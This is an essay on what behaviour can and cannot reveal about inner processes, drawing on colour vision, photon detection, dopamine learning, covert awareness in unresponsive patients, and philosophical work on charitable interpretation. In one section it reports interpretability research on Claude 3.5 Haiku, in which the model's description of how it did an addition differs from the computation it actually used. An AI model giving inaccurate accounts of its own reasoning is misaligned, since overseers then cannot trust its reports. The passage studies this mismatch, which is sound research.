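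A psychologist can use behaviour to refute a process that predicts something people don't do. Sternberg's straight line refuted parallel search with unlimited capacity, and a test with 256 digits is enough to show that Centaur lacks a human limit. Behaviour can also decide between two processes if they are described in enough detail to find a situation where they would produce different results, and if the test's assumptions are sound. It can't show that no other process would have passed the same test. Nor can it reveal a difference that never affects observable behaviour, such as the number of states in the boxes with the lamp, which someone would see immediately on opening them.

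A psychologist who wants to know whether the second walker consults their reputation should therefore say what else the walker might be doing. If the walker might be consulting their own feelings instead, changing what their friends say should affect the answer only if they consult their reputation. If the walker might have consulted their reputation years ago and memorised the result, both processes would give the same answer until the friends changed their minds. The walker's answer would then change only if they still consult their reputation. It would be harder to tell whether a walker who remembers several friends' remarks recalls them one after another or all together. Response times and errors might rule out some versions of each account, but it would be easy to invent others that fit. For most purposes, including giving the walker advice, it wouldn't matter which account was true.

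## What was found when the inside could be measured

The arguments so far have mostly concerned what behaviour could reveal in principle. In a few cases, researchers inferred a hidden process from behaviour and somebody later measured it, so their inferences can be checked against the measurements.

### Three kinds of colour receptor

In 1802 Thomas Young proposed that the eye contains three substances that respond to light, each most sensitive to a different part of the spectrum. He thought it almost inconceivable that every point on the retina had a separate receptor for every colour, so he reasoned that a few kinds must together detect them all.

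Better evidence came from colour matching, which the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described in *On the Theory of Compound Colours* (1860). He built a box in which an observer saw white light beside a mixture of three narrow bands of the spectrum, and adjusted the bands until the two sides looked the same. The resulting matches obey ordinary arithmetic. Suppose that white matches 2 units of red, 3 of green and 1 of blue, and that it also matches 4 units of yellow, 1 of green and 1 of blue. Then:

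4Y + G + B = 2R + 3G + B, so Y = ½R + ½G

Half a unit of red and half a unit of green should therefore look like one unit of that yellow, and they do, although the two lights are physically different. Most people need three adjustable lights to match every colour, and three are enough if the observer may sometimes add one of them to the colour being matched.

The need for three adjustable lights makes sense if a receptor can signal only how much light it has caught, not its wavelength. Two lights will then look identical whenever each kind of receptor catches the same amount from both. With three kinds of receptor, there are three amounts to match, which takes three adjustable lights. Two lights would be enough if there were only two kinds of receptor, and three would usually fail if there were four.

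Colour matching couldn't show which wavelengths each receptor responded to. If the three receptors catch amounts a, b and c of light, an eye whose receptors signalled a + b, a − b and c instead would make exactly the same matches, because two lights that agree on the first set also agree on the second. Researchers narrowed the choice by testing colour-blind people who need only two lights to match any colour, assuming that these people lack one kind of receptor and that their other two are normal. Even so, the three signals might have arisen at a later stage than the receptors.

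Marks, Dobelle and MacNichol settled that question in *Visual Pigments of Single Primate Cones* (1964) by passing a fine beam of light through single cones, the receptors for daylight vision, from human and monkey retinas. They reported three types, which absorbed most strongly in the yellow, green and violet. Until then, they wrote, there had been "no direct and unequivocal evidence" for several kinds of receptor. In a review, *Retinal Mechanisms of Color Vision* (1964), MacNichol judged that the new experiments justified Young's conclusions.

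Later researchers also checked the assumption behind the counting argument. *Spectral sensitivity of cones of the monkey Macaca fascicularis* (1987) reports recordings of the electric current from 41 single cones, which fell into three groups with peak sensitivities at about 430, 531 and 561 nanometres. A cone's response to a flash depended on how many photons (particles of light) it absorbed, not on their wavelength.

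*Cone Photoreceptor Sensitivities and Unique Hue Chromatic Responses* reports that behavioural and direct estimates of where cone sensitivity peaks mostly agree. The agreement is a little less impressive than it sounds, because many of the behavioural estimates already use measurements from cones. But Young and Maxwell inferred the number of receptor types without those measurements.

In *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision*, Schmidt, Boehm and colleagues (2019) aimed tiny spots of light at individual cones in living people. A cone's type helped to predict the colour the person reported, but reports varied considerably between cones of the same type. Colour matching had revealed the first step in seeing colour, but not the later steps.

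### One photon is enough for a rod

In *Energy, Quanta, and Vision* (1942), Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne measured how little light a person could see. They kept observers in the dark for at least half an hour, then showed them blue-green flashes lasting a thousandth of a second, aimed at a part of the retina with plenty of rods, the receptors for dim light. To be seen 60 per cent of the time, a flash had to deliver between 54 and 148 photons to the surface of the eye.

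Most of those photons never reach a rod. About 4 per cent bounce off the cornea, half of the rest disappear inside the eye, and the rods absorb at most a fifth of those that arrive at the retina. The number that they absorb is therefore at most:

54 × 0.96 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 5, or 148 × 0.96 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 14

Each flash fell on about 500 rods. If 5 photons land at random among 500 rods, the chance that any rod gets two of them is about 2 per cent. With 14 photons it is about 17 per cent. People saw the flashes far more often than that, so a rod must be able to respond to a single photon.

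Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne also estimated the number of photons in a way that did not depend on how much light the eye loses. The number a flash delivers varies by chance, so if the rods absorb a photons on average, and a person needs n of them to see the flash, the probability of seeing it is:

P = 1 − Σ aᵏe⁻ᵃ/k!, summed from k = 0 to n − 1

If a flash that someone sees half the time is made twice as bright, they should see it 75 per cent of the time if one photon is enough, and 97 per cent of the time if they need six. The steepness of the measured curves, which plot how often people saw a flash against its brightness, implied that they needed between five and eight photons, in good agreement with the first calculation.

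That agreement was somewhat lucky. In 1956 Horace Barlow pointed out that the eye might produce false signals, in which case the steepness would also depend on how willing people were to say they had seen something. His objection casts doubt on the estimate of how many photons a person needs, but much less on the conclusion about a single rod, which follows from how thinly the photons are spread.

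In 1979 Denis Baylor, Trevor Lamb and King-Wai Yau tested that conclusion by drawing part of a single toad rod into a fine glass tube and recording its current. Identical dim flashes produced either no response, a small pulse, or a pulse about twice the size, as expected if each absorbed photon adds one small pulse. If a rod absorbs an average of half a photon per flash, 61 per cent of flashes should produce no response, 30 per cent a small pulse and 8 per cent a pulse twice the size.

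Recordings from monkey rods in 1984 also supported Barlow. Each rod produced a false pulse in complete darkness about once every 160 seconds, or roughly three a second among 500 rods. A brain that treated every pulse as light would see flashes that weren't there, which may be why a person usually needs several photons to see a flash even though one is enough to trigger a rod.

### Learning from surprise

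The two inferences about receptors concern the first stage of taking in information. Psychologists usually hope to infer something closer to how learning works. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats to fear a noise by following it with an electric shock. He then presented the noise and a light together, followed by the same shock. He found that the noise had "blocked" learning about the light. When he later showed the light alone, these rats hardly feared it, although rats that had skipped the noise-only training did.

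Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking in 1972 by proposing that animals learn only when something surprises them:

ΔV = α(λ − V)

V is how much shock the animal expects from all the signals present, λ is how much it gets, α is a learning rate, and ΔV is the change in what it expects from each signal. If λ is 100 and α is 0.2, a rat that already expects 100 from the noise has an error (λ − V) of 0 and learns nothing about the light. For a rat that expects nothing, the error is 100, so the noise and the light each gain 20. On the next trial the error is 60, and each gains 12.

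Other psychologists suggested instead that the rat might stop paying attention to the light because it provides no new information, or that it might learn about the light without showing it, as Tolman's unfed rats learned their maze.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the surprise theory with recordings of neurons in monkeys that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. They used a version of the theory that calculates the error from moment to moment:

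error = reward now + reward expected from here on − reward expected a moment ago

Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1. An unexpected drop produces an error of +1, and the neurons fired a burst when one came. Once a monkey has learned that a light predicts the juice, the error of +1 should move to the light, leaving an error of 0 at the juice. The burst did move to the light. If the juice then fails to come, the error is −1 at the moment it was due, and the neurons fell nearly silent at that moment.

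These findings closely match a theory that was first based on experiments on fear in rats. In a 2013 blocking experiment, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons when the sugar they expected arrived. The rats learned about a signal that they would otherwise have ignored, so dopamine can cause learning as well as accompany it.

However, both the behaviour and the dopamine signal have turned out to be more complicated. In 2016 Elisa Maes and colleagues reported fifteen failed attempts to produce blocking in rats and mice, which suggests that blocking depends on conditions nobody has fully identified. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine helps animals work backwards from a reward to its likely causes. When they gave mice sugar at random times, the dopamine response to the sugar grew with experience. Simple versions of the surprise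 theory do not predict this growth, because the sugar never became more surprising.

Lechen Qian and colleagues defended the surprise theory in 2025. They found that it could explain how dopamine changes when a signal stops being informative, if it included a suitable account of what situation the animal thinks it is in. They also found that the rival theory fitted their results less well. The defence is reasonable, but it gives theorists another part of the theory to adjust, as in the dispute over mental images. Recording the neurons has ruled out many theories of learning, but more than one still remains.

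### Patients who cannot show that they understand

Doctors test people with severe brain injuries by asking them to do things, such as move a hand. If a patient never obeys, it is natural to infer that the patient doesn't understand. According to *Can she hear me?*, movement was traditionally doctors' only reliable sign of understanding.

Clinicians made some of their mistakes by observing behaviour badly. *Global glucose metabolism rate as diagnostic marker for disorder of consciousness* reports that teams relying on clinical consensus have misdiagnosed as many as 40 per cent of patients thought to be unresponsive, which is why guidelines recommend a standard set of bedside tests. But no bedside test can detect understanding in a patient who cannot move.

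In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues put a woman diagnosed as vegetative into a brain scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis, and then to imagine walking through her house. Her brain activity changed with the instructions in the same way as healthy volunteers' did.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024, *New England Journal of Medicine*) is the largest study of such hidden responses. Six centres gave 353 adults instructions such as "imagine opening and closing your hand". They tested for responses with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, or both. Of the 241 patients who didn't visibly obey commands, 60 (25 per cent) responded on fMRI, EEG or both. Of those 60, 32 had shown other signs of awareness at the bedside, such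 as following something with their eyes. The other 28 had a diagnosis of coma or vegetative state.

The brain tests also missed 62 per cent of the patients who did respond visibly, detecting a response in only 43 of 112. The tests are demanding because the patient has to keep up the task for minutes, and some healthy volunteers fail them too. The two methods also agreed barely more often than they would by chance. A brain test can therefore show that a patient understands, but failing one is very weak evidence that a patient does not. The figure of 25 per cent is also unreliable for patients in general, since the centres' own figures ranged from 2 to 45 per cent.

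Methods for finding these responses can also give false alarms. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, rebuilt ten published EEG methods and ran them on recordings from patients who had been given no command. Seven of the methods wrongly detected a response in no more than 7 per cent of patients, but the other three did so in 14 to 23 per cent.

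One of those three methods had a threshold so low that a patient would pass by luck about 12 per cent of the time. Over seven attempts, luck alone would let 59 per cent of patients pass at least once (1 − 0.88⁷), and in the recordings 63 per cent did. Another method treated several measurements from a single command as independent evidence. After Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, the method raised false alarms in under 1 per cent of new patients and still detected 93 per cent of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining a movement and resting. But it could seldom distinguish imagined movements of the left hand from those of the right, so it may detect that someone is engaged in a task without showing which one.

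False alarms make a great difference to how many patients have hidden abilities. Suppose that a proportion p of the unresponsive patients can follow commands, and that they pass a brain test as often as the patients who visibly responded, 38 per cent of the time. If the rest pass by mistake at a rate f, then:

0.38p + f(1 − p) = 0.25, so p = (0.25 − f) / (0.38 − f)

| False-alarm rate (f) | Patients who can follow commands (p) |
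|---|---|
| 0% | 66% |
| 5% | 61% |
| 14% | 46% |
| 23% | 13% |

Nobody knows which row is correct. Gorenshtein and colleagues stress that their results do not show that the patients in earlier studies were false alarms. The centres in the 2024 study also used several methods, including fMRI, and hidden abilities may be harder to detect than visible ones.

*Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* describes a study that used near-infrared light and found hidden responses in 7 of 50 patients with no behavioural signs of awareness. Those seven were also more likely to have a good outcome later, which is some evidence that the responses were not just noise.

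The scanner corrected the old inference, but it does not quite measure understanding directly. A doctor still gives an instruction and watches for a response, in blood flow or electrical activity rather than a moving hand. This is more convincing than ordinary reverse inference from brain activity, because the activity has to start and stop when the doctor asks. The original mistake was to assume that a mental process was absent because a behaviour was absent, when an injury could have broken the connection between them.

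### A program that adds in an unexpected way

Researchers can record all of a language model's internal states and change any of them to see what happens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what researchers found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, as the model added 36 and 59.

The model added 36 and 59 using two pathways. One estimated that the total was near 92, and the other computed the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying 1, which is also what anyone who learned addition at school would guess it had done.

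The researchers checked that the model used these parts. In another text, it used the same "6 plus 9" component to predict the year 1995. When they replaced that component with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

The model's mistakes might not have revealed its method. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, but so would a system whose rough estimate was ten too low. Asking the model didn't help either. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, and learned to do arithmetic separately. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers likewise gave plausible reasons that had little to do with the position of the stockings.

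Access to the inside doesn't guarantee a complete explanation. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, may introduce its own errors, and takes hours of work even for a short prompt. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for different digit positions in other models, and cited another team's proposal that models represent numbers as a kind of helix. It concluded that there was still no unified understanding of how models do basic arithmetic.

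van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels of evidence about what such a system is doing. Their example is a story in which Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and somebody moves it to a green one while he is away. Behavioural evidence is that the model correctly answers that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard, which it might do because it has seen the story before. Representational evidence is that researchers can read from its internal states where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. But the model might contain that information without using it. For mechanistic evidence, researchers change the recorded belief from blue to green and see whether the answer changes too.

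Most of the evidence is still behavioural for every ability that van Duijn and colleagues review. Distinguishing behavioural, representational and mechanistic evidence is also useful outside computing. Recording dopamine neurons provided representational evidence, and activating them in rats provided mechanistic evidence. Nobody has done anything comparable for the unresponsive patients.

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) repeats the warning from Centaur's critics about similar behaviour, but argues that when models and people behave differently, they must have different mechanisms. That claim is too strong, because one mechanism can produce different behaviour under different conditions. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, a child may understand what Maxi believes and still fail the test because the wording was confusing.

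*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes using behavioural tests to specify what researchers should look for inside a model, much as neuroscientists used zebrafish behaviour to work out what to look for in the brain. Researchers measuring the cones had similar guidance from Maxwell's colour-matching experiments. They knew that three types of cone would explain his results and two would not.

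### Why some inferences did better than others

The inferences about colour and single photons answered narrow questions about how many kinds of receptor there are and how many photons a rod needs to respond. The answers were numbers, so any errors would have been easy to find. Whether a patient understands is a much broader question, and doctors concluded from patients' silence that they did not, without ruling out paralysis.

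Maxwell and Hecht also controlled almost everything that reached the eye. They could choose a wavelength or estimate the photons in a flash, but a psychologist can't control everything the second walker's friends have ever said. Very little happens between a photon and a rod, while many processes lie between reading "I like to go on walks" and ticking a box, and a theorist can adjust the assumptions about each one.

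Precise predictions and experimental control do not guarantee success. The surprise theory of learning makes numerical predictions, and experimenters can control when a monkey gets its juice, but researchers still disagree about what dopamine signals. Few psychological theories are that precise. Studies that record the brains of people sorted by personality type, for example, start from a much vaguer question.

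These cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often inferences from behaviour are right. The colour and photon inferences are famous partly because they were right, while most of the wrong guesses of the nineteenth century are no longer in textbooks. The cases also include only processes that someone has found a way to measure directly. Scientists could measure receptors early because they can isolate a single cell and shine a light on it. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for the process of consulting one's reputation, so the successes probably make behavioural inference look more reliable than it is for the processes that most interest psychologists.

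The colour case also departs from the placeholder argument in that people kept using the behavioural measure after the cones were measured directly. Engineers still specify colours with curves from matching experiments, because they need to know which lights look the same to people.

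## Charity in interpreting behaviour

When Maxwell's observers told him two lights matched, he assumed they saw a match and meant to say so. If they had lied, or had used "the same" to mean "different", he would have drawn the wrong conclusions about colour vision. So even his carefully controlled experiment relied on charity, as Dennett's intentional stance does.

Charity matters even more to an investigator who wants to know what someone believes or wants. Suppose Karl never takes cake at office parties. The pale flakes on top of today's cake are coconut, but when a colleague offers him a slice, he says, "No thanks, it's got nuts in it."

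Whether Karl should refuse depends on what he believes about the cake and also on what he wants. Say that refusing is worth 0 to him, cake without nuts is worth 1, and cake with nuts is worth −20, because he is allergic. If he thinks there is a probability p that the cake contains nuts, the expected value of a slice is:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−20) = 1 − 21p

This is negative whenever p is above 1/21, so he should refuse even if he thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance of nuts. If nuts merely spoil the taste, and cake with nuts is worth −1, the expected value is 1 − 2p, and he should refuse only if he thinks nuts more likely than not. His refusal therefore fits either a slight suspicion and a serious allergy, or a strong suspicion and a mild dislike. An observer who knew what he wanted could work out something about what he believed, or the reverse, but only by assuming he picks the option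 he expects to be better. If he picked at random, the observer could learn nothing about either from his refusal.

### Three ways of being charitable

The philosopher Donald Davidson found the same difficulty in speech. In his 1973 essay "Radical Interpretation", he asked what evidence could justify an interpretation of a speaker whose language we don't know. *Davidson*, a guide to the essay on an internet philosophy forum, goes through his example of Kurt, who says "Es regnet". We can't use Kurt's beliefs or the meanings of his words as evidence, because those are what we are trying to find out. But we can notice that he and other German speakers accept the sentence as true when it is raining near them, and guess that it means "It is raining".

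The guess is reasonable only if Kurt is usually right about the weather. If he and his neighbours believed that it was raining whenever the sun shone, we would conclude that "Es regnet" means that it is sunny. Davidson held that we have no reason to think a creature has beliefs unless we can interpret it as having beliefs that are largely consistent and largely true by our standards. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973–74) called charity "not an option, but a condition of having a workable theory".

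His example is a friend who sees a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". (Both are two-masted sailing boats.) The friend may have mistaken one boat for the other, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently. By the same reasoning, if Karl has had a good look at the flakes and can recognise coconut, he probably counts coconut as a nut and is right about the cake.

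Davidson wanted interpreters to find as much agreement as possible, while allowing for mistakes they could explain. Richard Grandy thought agreement was the wrong aim, and in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973) he named an alternative, the principle of humanity. According to MDWiki's *Principle of humanity*, the principle is that we should attribute to other people the attitudes we suppose we would have in their circumstances, including our mistakes.

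To see the difference, suppose there is also a walnut cake in the kitchen, which Karl knows nothing about. If "it" referred to that cake, his remark would be true, but nobody would interpret him this way, because he would be right only by an inexplicable coincidence. Karl has probably made the mistake we would have made, since coconut flakes look much like almonds from across a table. Grandy's own example had a similar structure. A man at a party makes a remark about "the man with a martini", which is false of the water-drinker he can see holding a martini glass but true of somebody out of sight in the garden.

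In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the particles, and asked how those facts settle what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis's version of charity is close to Grandy's. He preferred to give Karl the errors we would have made with his evidence and training, rather than the cruder option of giving him our own beliefs. Lewis admitted that this judges Karl by our own opinions about what is reasonable, and asked, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

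Lewis added the requirement that Karl's beliefs and desires together give him good reasons for whatever he does, so that, roughly, he always takes the option with the highest expected value. He thought Davidson's method relied too much on what people say and too little on what else they do. Suppose Karl ate a bag of almonds an hour before the party. Believing that the cake contains nuts would then give him no reason to refuse it. Lewis would look for a different desire, such as avoiding cake without offending the baker, and would treat the remark about nuts as an excuse.

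Somebody could test all these interpretations by telling Karl that the flakes are coconut. If he says that this is what he meant, he uses the word "nuts" broadly. If he looks surprised and takes a slice, he had made a mistake. If he immediately thinks of another reason to refuse, he was probably making an excuse. Davidson, Grandy and Lewis might well agree after seeing his response, because their principles differ mainly in which interpretation to try first.

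### Loving cake and always refusing it

Now suppose that Karl isn't worried about nuts, and would refuse any cake in any situation that anybody could arrange. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that nobody can conclude from his behaviour alone that he doesn't like cake, even though that conclusion seems obvious.

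They describe a person using two functions. The reward function, R, states how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those values into behaviour, and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. If π is the person's behaviour in every possible situation, then:

p(R) = π

An observer sees π and wants to know R. Here are three of the possibilities for Karl:

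| Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Planner | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | Picks the action with the highest value | Refuses |
| +1 | −1 | Picks the action with the lowest value | Refuses |
| 0 | 0 | Refuses whatever the values are | Refuses |

In the first row, Karl dislikes cake and is good at getting what he wants. In the second, he loves cake and is perfectly bad at getting it. The planner in the third row ignores values, so any set of values can be paired with it and still fit what Karl does. More observation can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what Karl would do in every situation.

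This matters to anyone who wants to do Karl a favour. Suppose a colleague is deciding whether to put a slice of cake on his desk. Leaving it would be worth +1 to him if he loves cake and −1 if he hates it, and not leaving it would be worth the reverse. If she guesses wrong, he ends up 2 points worse off than he could have been. If she tosses a coin, he is 1 point worse off on average, whether he loves cake or hates it, and she can't guarantee a smaller average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a general theorem which implies that, whatever a helper does, the person being helped could have values for which the loss is at least half of the worst possible.

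It is tempting to reply that the second row is absurdly complicated. Karl would have to work out what he would most enjoy and then do the opposite. Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits, a rule known as Occam's razor, and surely it favours the first row. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For any planner p, they define a reversed planner, −p, which does what p would do if all the values had the opposite sign:

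−p(R) = p(−R)

If we reverse both the planner and the values, the two changes cancel out:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Turning one explanation into the other takes only a couple of minus signs, however complicated the person is. Written as programs, the two explanations are therefore about the same length, so simplicity gives us no good reason to choose between them.

The explanation in the third row may even be simpler than the true one. A program that encodes "Karl does this, and values nothing" needs to be only slightly longer than a description of what he does, and no explanation that reproduces his behaviour can be much shorter than that description. A realistic explanation would also have to record which of his refusals were mistakes. Perhaps he would have enjoyed the lemon cake at Christmas but was too shy to take it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this extra information makes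 the realistic explanation longer, though they present this part as a conjecture. Their results also require a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the true explanation was the shortest.

Evolution doesn't settle the matter either. Natural selection would remove animals that wanted food and always did the opposite of what they wanted, but it wouldn't remove animals that wanted to starve and had the same flaw, because they would eat well.

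### What has to be added

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need what they call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational, and we can't get them from observation alone. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

One plausible assumption is that people usually get what they want when a choice is easy and its results are immediate. Taking a slice of cake is a very easy choice, so this assumption favours the view that Karl dislikes cake. He could still want a comfortable retirement and fail to save for one. Another plausible assumption is that people who say they regret something usually do. If Karl went home every week and complained that he never got any cake, we could then conclude that he likes it and that something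 is stopping him. Without this assumption, his complaints would just be more behaviour that a reversed Karl would also produce.

Lewis had allowed for such a result. He wrote that if anyone proved that all the known constraints on interpretation allowed two perfect solutions, they would have proved that some constraints were missing. He also thought that desire was connected to action partly by definition, so a state that would not move Karl towards cake under any circumstances isn't a love of cake.

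In that sense, the second row of the table misuses the word "loves". This answers the case of the perfectly reversed Karl well, but it helps less with the shy Karl, who likes cake but refuses it when people are watching. Lewis's definition requires only that desires more or less fit behaviour, and with real people the question is usually how badly they fit.

Looking inside the mind might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and decides to call, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money, or she may be attracted to her opponent, Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. In the first case she infers from her cards that she will probably win, and in the second she infers from Bob's confident manner that his hand is even better. Her action is the same either way, but someone who could read her reasoning like a computer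 program could tell which motive she had from the information it used. They would first have to know that the part labelled "probability of winning" really represented that probability. This is the coordination problem again, so direct measurement would still need some interpretation.

### Systematic error

People do make systematic mistakes, and an interpreter can be too charitable to notice them. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, set out five versions of the rule, from the weakest to the strongest:

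1. Don't assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Don't give that interpretation any special advantage.
3. Don't call people irrational unless you have good evidence about what they are doing instead of reasoning correctly.
4. Call them irrational only if the evidence is overwhelming.
5. Never call them irrational.

Thagard and Nisbett accepted the third version. They thought the first two were too weak to be useful and the last two would prevent psychologists from discovering how people actually think.

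One of their examples comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people about two hospitals, one with about 15 births a day and the other with about 45. People tended to think that days with an unusual proportion of boys would be equally common at both. But small samples vary more, so if boys and girls are equally likely, more than 60 per cent of the babies will be boys on about 15 per cent of days at the smaller hospital and about 7 per cent at the larger one. In another study, people predicted very high grades for a student with a very good sense of humour, just as they did for one with very high intelligence scores, even though they didn't believe humour and grades were closely related.

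An observer can nearly always find a hidden reason for a mistake. When people bet badly in experiments, some critics suggested that they were trying to maximise their amusement or self-esteem rather than their winnings. Thagard and Nisbett accepted that this might be true, but they wanted independent evidence for it. Suppose that Karl refuses all cake because one slice once made him ill. He seems to have judged every cake from a sample of one. A very charitable colleague might say that he is sensibly avoiding cake for peace of mind. If so, he should be careful about other risky food too, and if he eats street-stall oysters without worrying, the colleague should drop the idea. If the colleague keeps excusing the mistake, nobody will point it out to Karl. Thagard and Nisbett make a similar point about education, since training improves people's statistical reasoning, but nobody would offer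 it to people whose reasoning they had already assumed was sound.

This is a convincing case against the two strongest versions, at least for reasoning. Thagard and Nisbett admitted that charity is easier to justify for choices, because any choice may depend on beliefs and desires that nobody has noticed. Their criticism of Davidson is less successful. They thought he required most of people's beliefs to be true, and they replied that people are often wrong. But he had allowed for mistakes that an interpreter can explain. The experiments also rely on charity. Kahneman and Tversky could discover a mistake about sample sizes only by assuming that people had understood the question, were trying to answer it correctly, and knew what hospitals and babies were.

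The evidence is less of a problem for the principle of humanity than for a rule of maximising agreement, because most of us would get the hospital question wrong too. Thagard and Nisbett quote the philosopher Stephen Stich, who thought we can comfortably describe someone's errors in terms of beliefs as long as we can imagine making the same errors ourselves.

Other philosophers doubt that interpretation requires charity at all. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argued that if Davidson were right, traditional doubts about whether there is an external world, or whether other people have minds, could never arise, which he thought absurd. Thagard and Nisbett report another of his arguments, that we can see which objects people interact with, and so can start to work out their beliefs without assuming that most of those beliefs are true. That seems partly right. If Karl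 is staring at the cake, he probably has some belief about it, but to work out what he believes, we still have to assume something about how he responds to what he sees.

Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, offers a way to keep charity and still find people irrational. He argues that translators need charity when they are putting together a provisional first version. On this view, we use charity because we have to start somewhere, and we rely on it less as we learn more about the person.

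### The opposite rule for animals

Students of animal behaviour have traditionally started with the least charitable interpretation. In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan advised them never to explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do, a rule now known as Morgan's canon. His terrier, Tony, could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn this by accident, while he was poking his head through the railings to look at the road. A visitor who hadn't seen that might have supposed that Tony understood latches.

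Suppose Karl's dog leaves a cake alone while he is in the room and eats it when he goes out. The dog may understand what Karl can and can't see. Or it may just have learned that it gets scolded when it takes food while he is nearby. Morgan's canon favours the second explanation.

Critics object that the canon is itself a bias. It protects us from overestimating animals by making us more likely to underestimate them, and it is not obvious why one mistake is worse than the other. The primatologist Frans de Waal called the second mistake "anthropodenial". He argued that when closely related species behave alike, the simplest assumption may be that their minds work alike, so simplicity doesn't always favour the lower faculty. In 2008 the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick proposed abandoning the canon and accepting whichever explanation the evidence supports, or neither if the evidence doesn't favour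 one.

People who start with different probabilities can draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment. Suppose that Karl stands behind a screen, where the dog can hear him but he can't see the table, and the dog eats the cake. Suppose also that this is four times as likely if the dog understands what Karl can see than if it doesn't. Someone who started with an open mind, at even odds, should now think it 80 per cent likely that the dog understands. Someone who followed the canon by starting at 10 per cent would reach odds of 4 to 9, or 31 per cent.

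There may be good reasons to start below 50 per cent, since dogs certainly learn by association, but those reasons should come from what we know about dogs. A defender of the lower explanation might suggest that the dog has only learned to look out for Karl's face. That is reasonable, and somebody should test it. But a defender who invents a new association after every experiment is doing what the critics of the betting experiments did, in the opposite direction. Morgan himself allowed that independent evidence of higher faculties could justify appealing to them.

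But I doubt anyone can weigh the hypotheses by evidence alone. Both explanations assume that the dog wants the cake and would rather not be scolded. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, such an assumption must come from somewhere other than the dog's behaviour. So even someone who follows Morgan's canon strictly is a little charitable to the dog.

### Charity to a theory

People also talk about being charitable to a theory or a test. Lander University's *The Principle of Charity* describes this as understanding a view in its strongest and most persuasive form before evaluating it. The reason is that refuting a weak version would not refute the strong one. We have to be charitable to Karl, however, to find out what he thinks at all, whereas the supporters of a theory can tell us what it predicts.

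Suppose an employer uses a quiz to sort staff into "abstainers" and "indulgers", on the theory that some people resist temptation in general, so someone who refuses cake should also save money. A fair test would treat this as a claim about tendencies, so it would be unfair to reject the theory because one abstainer has an overdraft. The test would also use the quiz as its designers intended and compare people with similar incomes, and the theory might pass even if it is crude.

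Defenders of a theory abuse charity when they blame every failure on misuse of the quiz or on people who got the wrong label. Suppose that half of all staff save money, and so do 50 of the 100 people labelled abstainers. The label then doesn't help predict who saves. But if a defender declares that the 50 who don't save were never true abstainers, all the remaining abstainers are savers, and the theory appears to be right every time. Labels assigned by coin toss would also get a perfect score if the failures were excluded in this way.

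Quizzes do sometimes give people the wrong label, so the excuse can be reasonable, but it should be possible to check it without looking at the failed prediction. The defender could say beforehand that at least 90 per cent of the labels are correct, and that 90 per cent of true abstainers save. Then at least 81 of the 100 should be savers (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), even if nobody with the wrong label saves, and a result of 50 would be a clear failure. Or someone who knows nothing about people's savings could assess them again and see whether the non-savers are more likely to have the wrong label.

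Interpreting a theory charitably can lead us to be unfair to the person it describes. If Karl says that "abstainer" doesn't describe him, a defender of the theory may reply that he lacks self-knowledge. Karl may lack it, as the shoppers in the stockings study did, but the defender has assumed that he is wrong in order to avoid considering that the quiz might be wrong.

### When charity is justified

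Charity is a reasonable default, because without some such assumption we couldn't infer anything from Karl's behaviour about what he believes or wants. Anyone who relies on it should say in advance what would change their mind. A colleague who thinks Karl dislikes cake might decide to give up this view if he regularly eats it at home. If she sets this test only after seeing him eat it there, she may too easily decide that home doesn't count.

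An observer should be equally charitable to rival explanations. Suppose she thinks Karl dislikes cake. She can reasonably attribute the slice he eats at his daughter's wedding to politeness, but then someone who thinks he likes cake and is shy can attribute one refusal at home to a large lunch. If each explanation gets one excuse and Karl goes on to refuse cake at home twenty times, shyness explains his behaviour much less well than dislike does.

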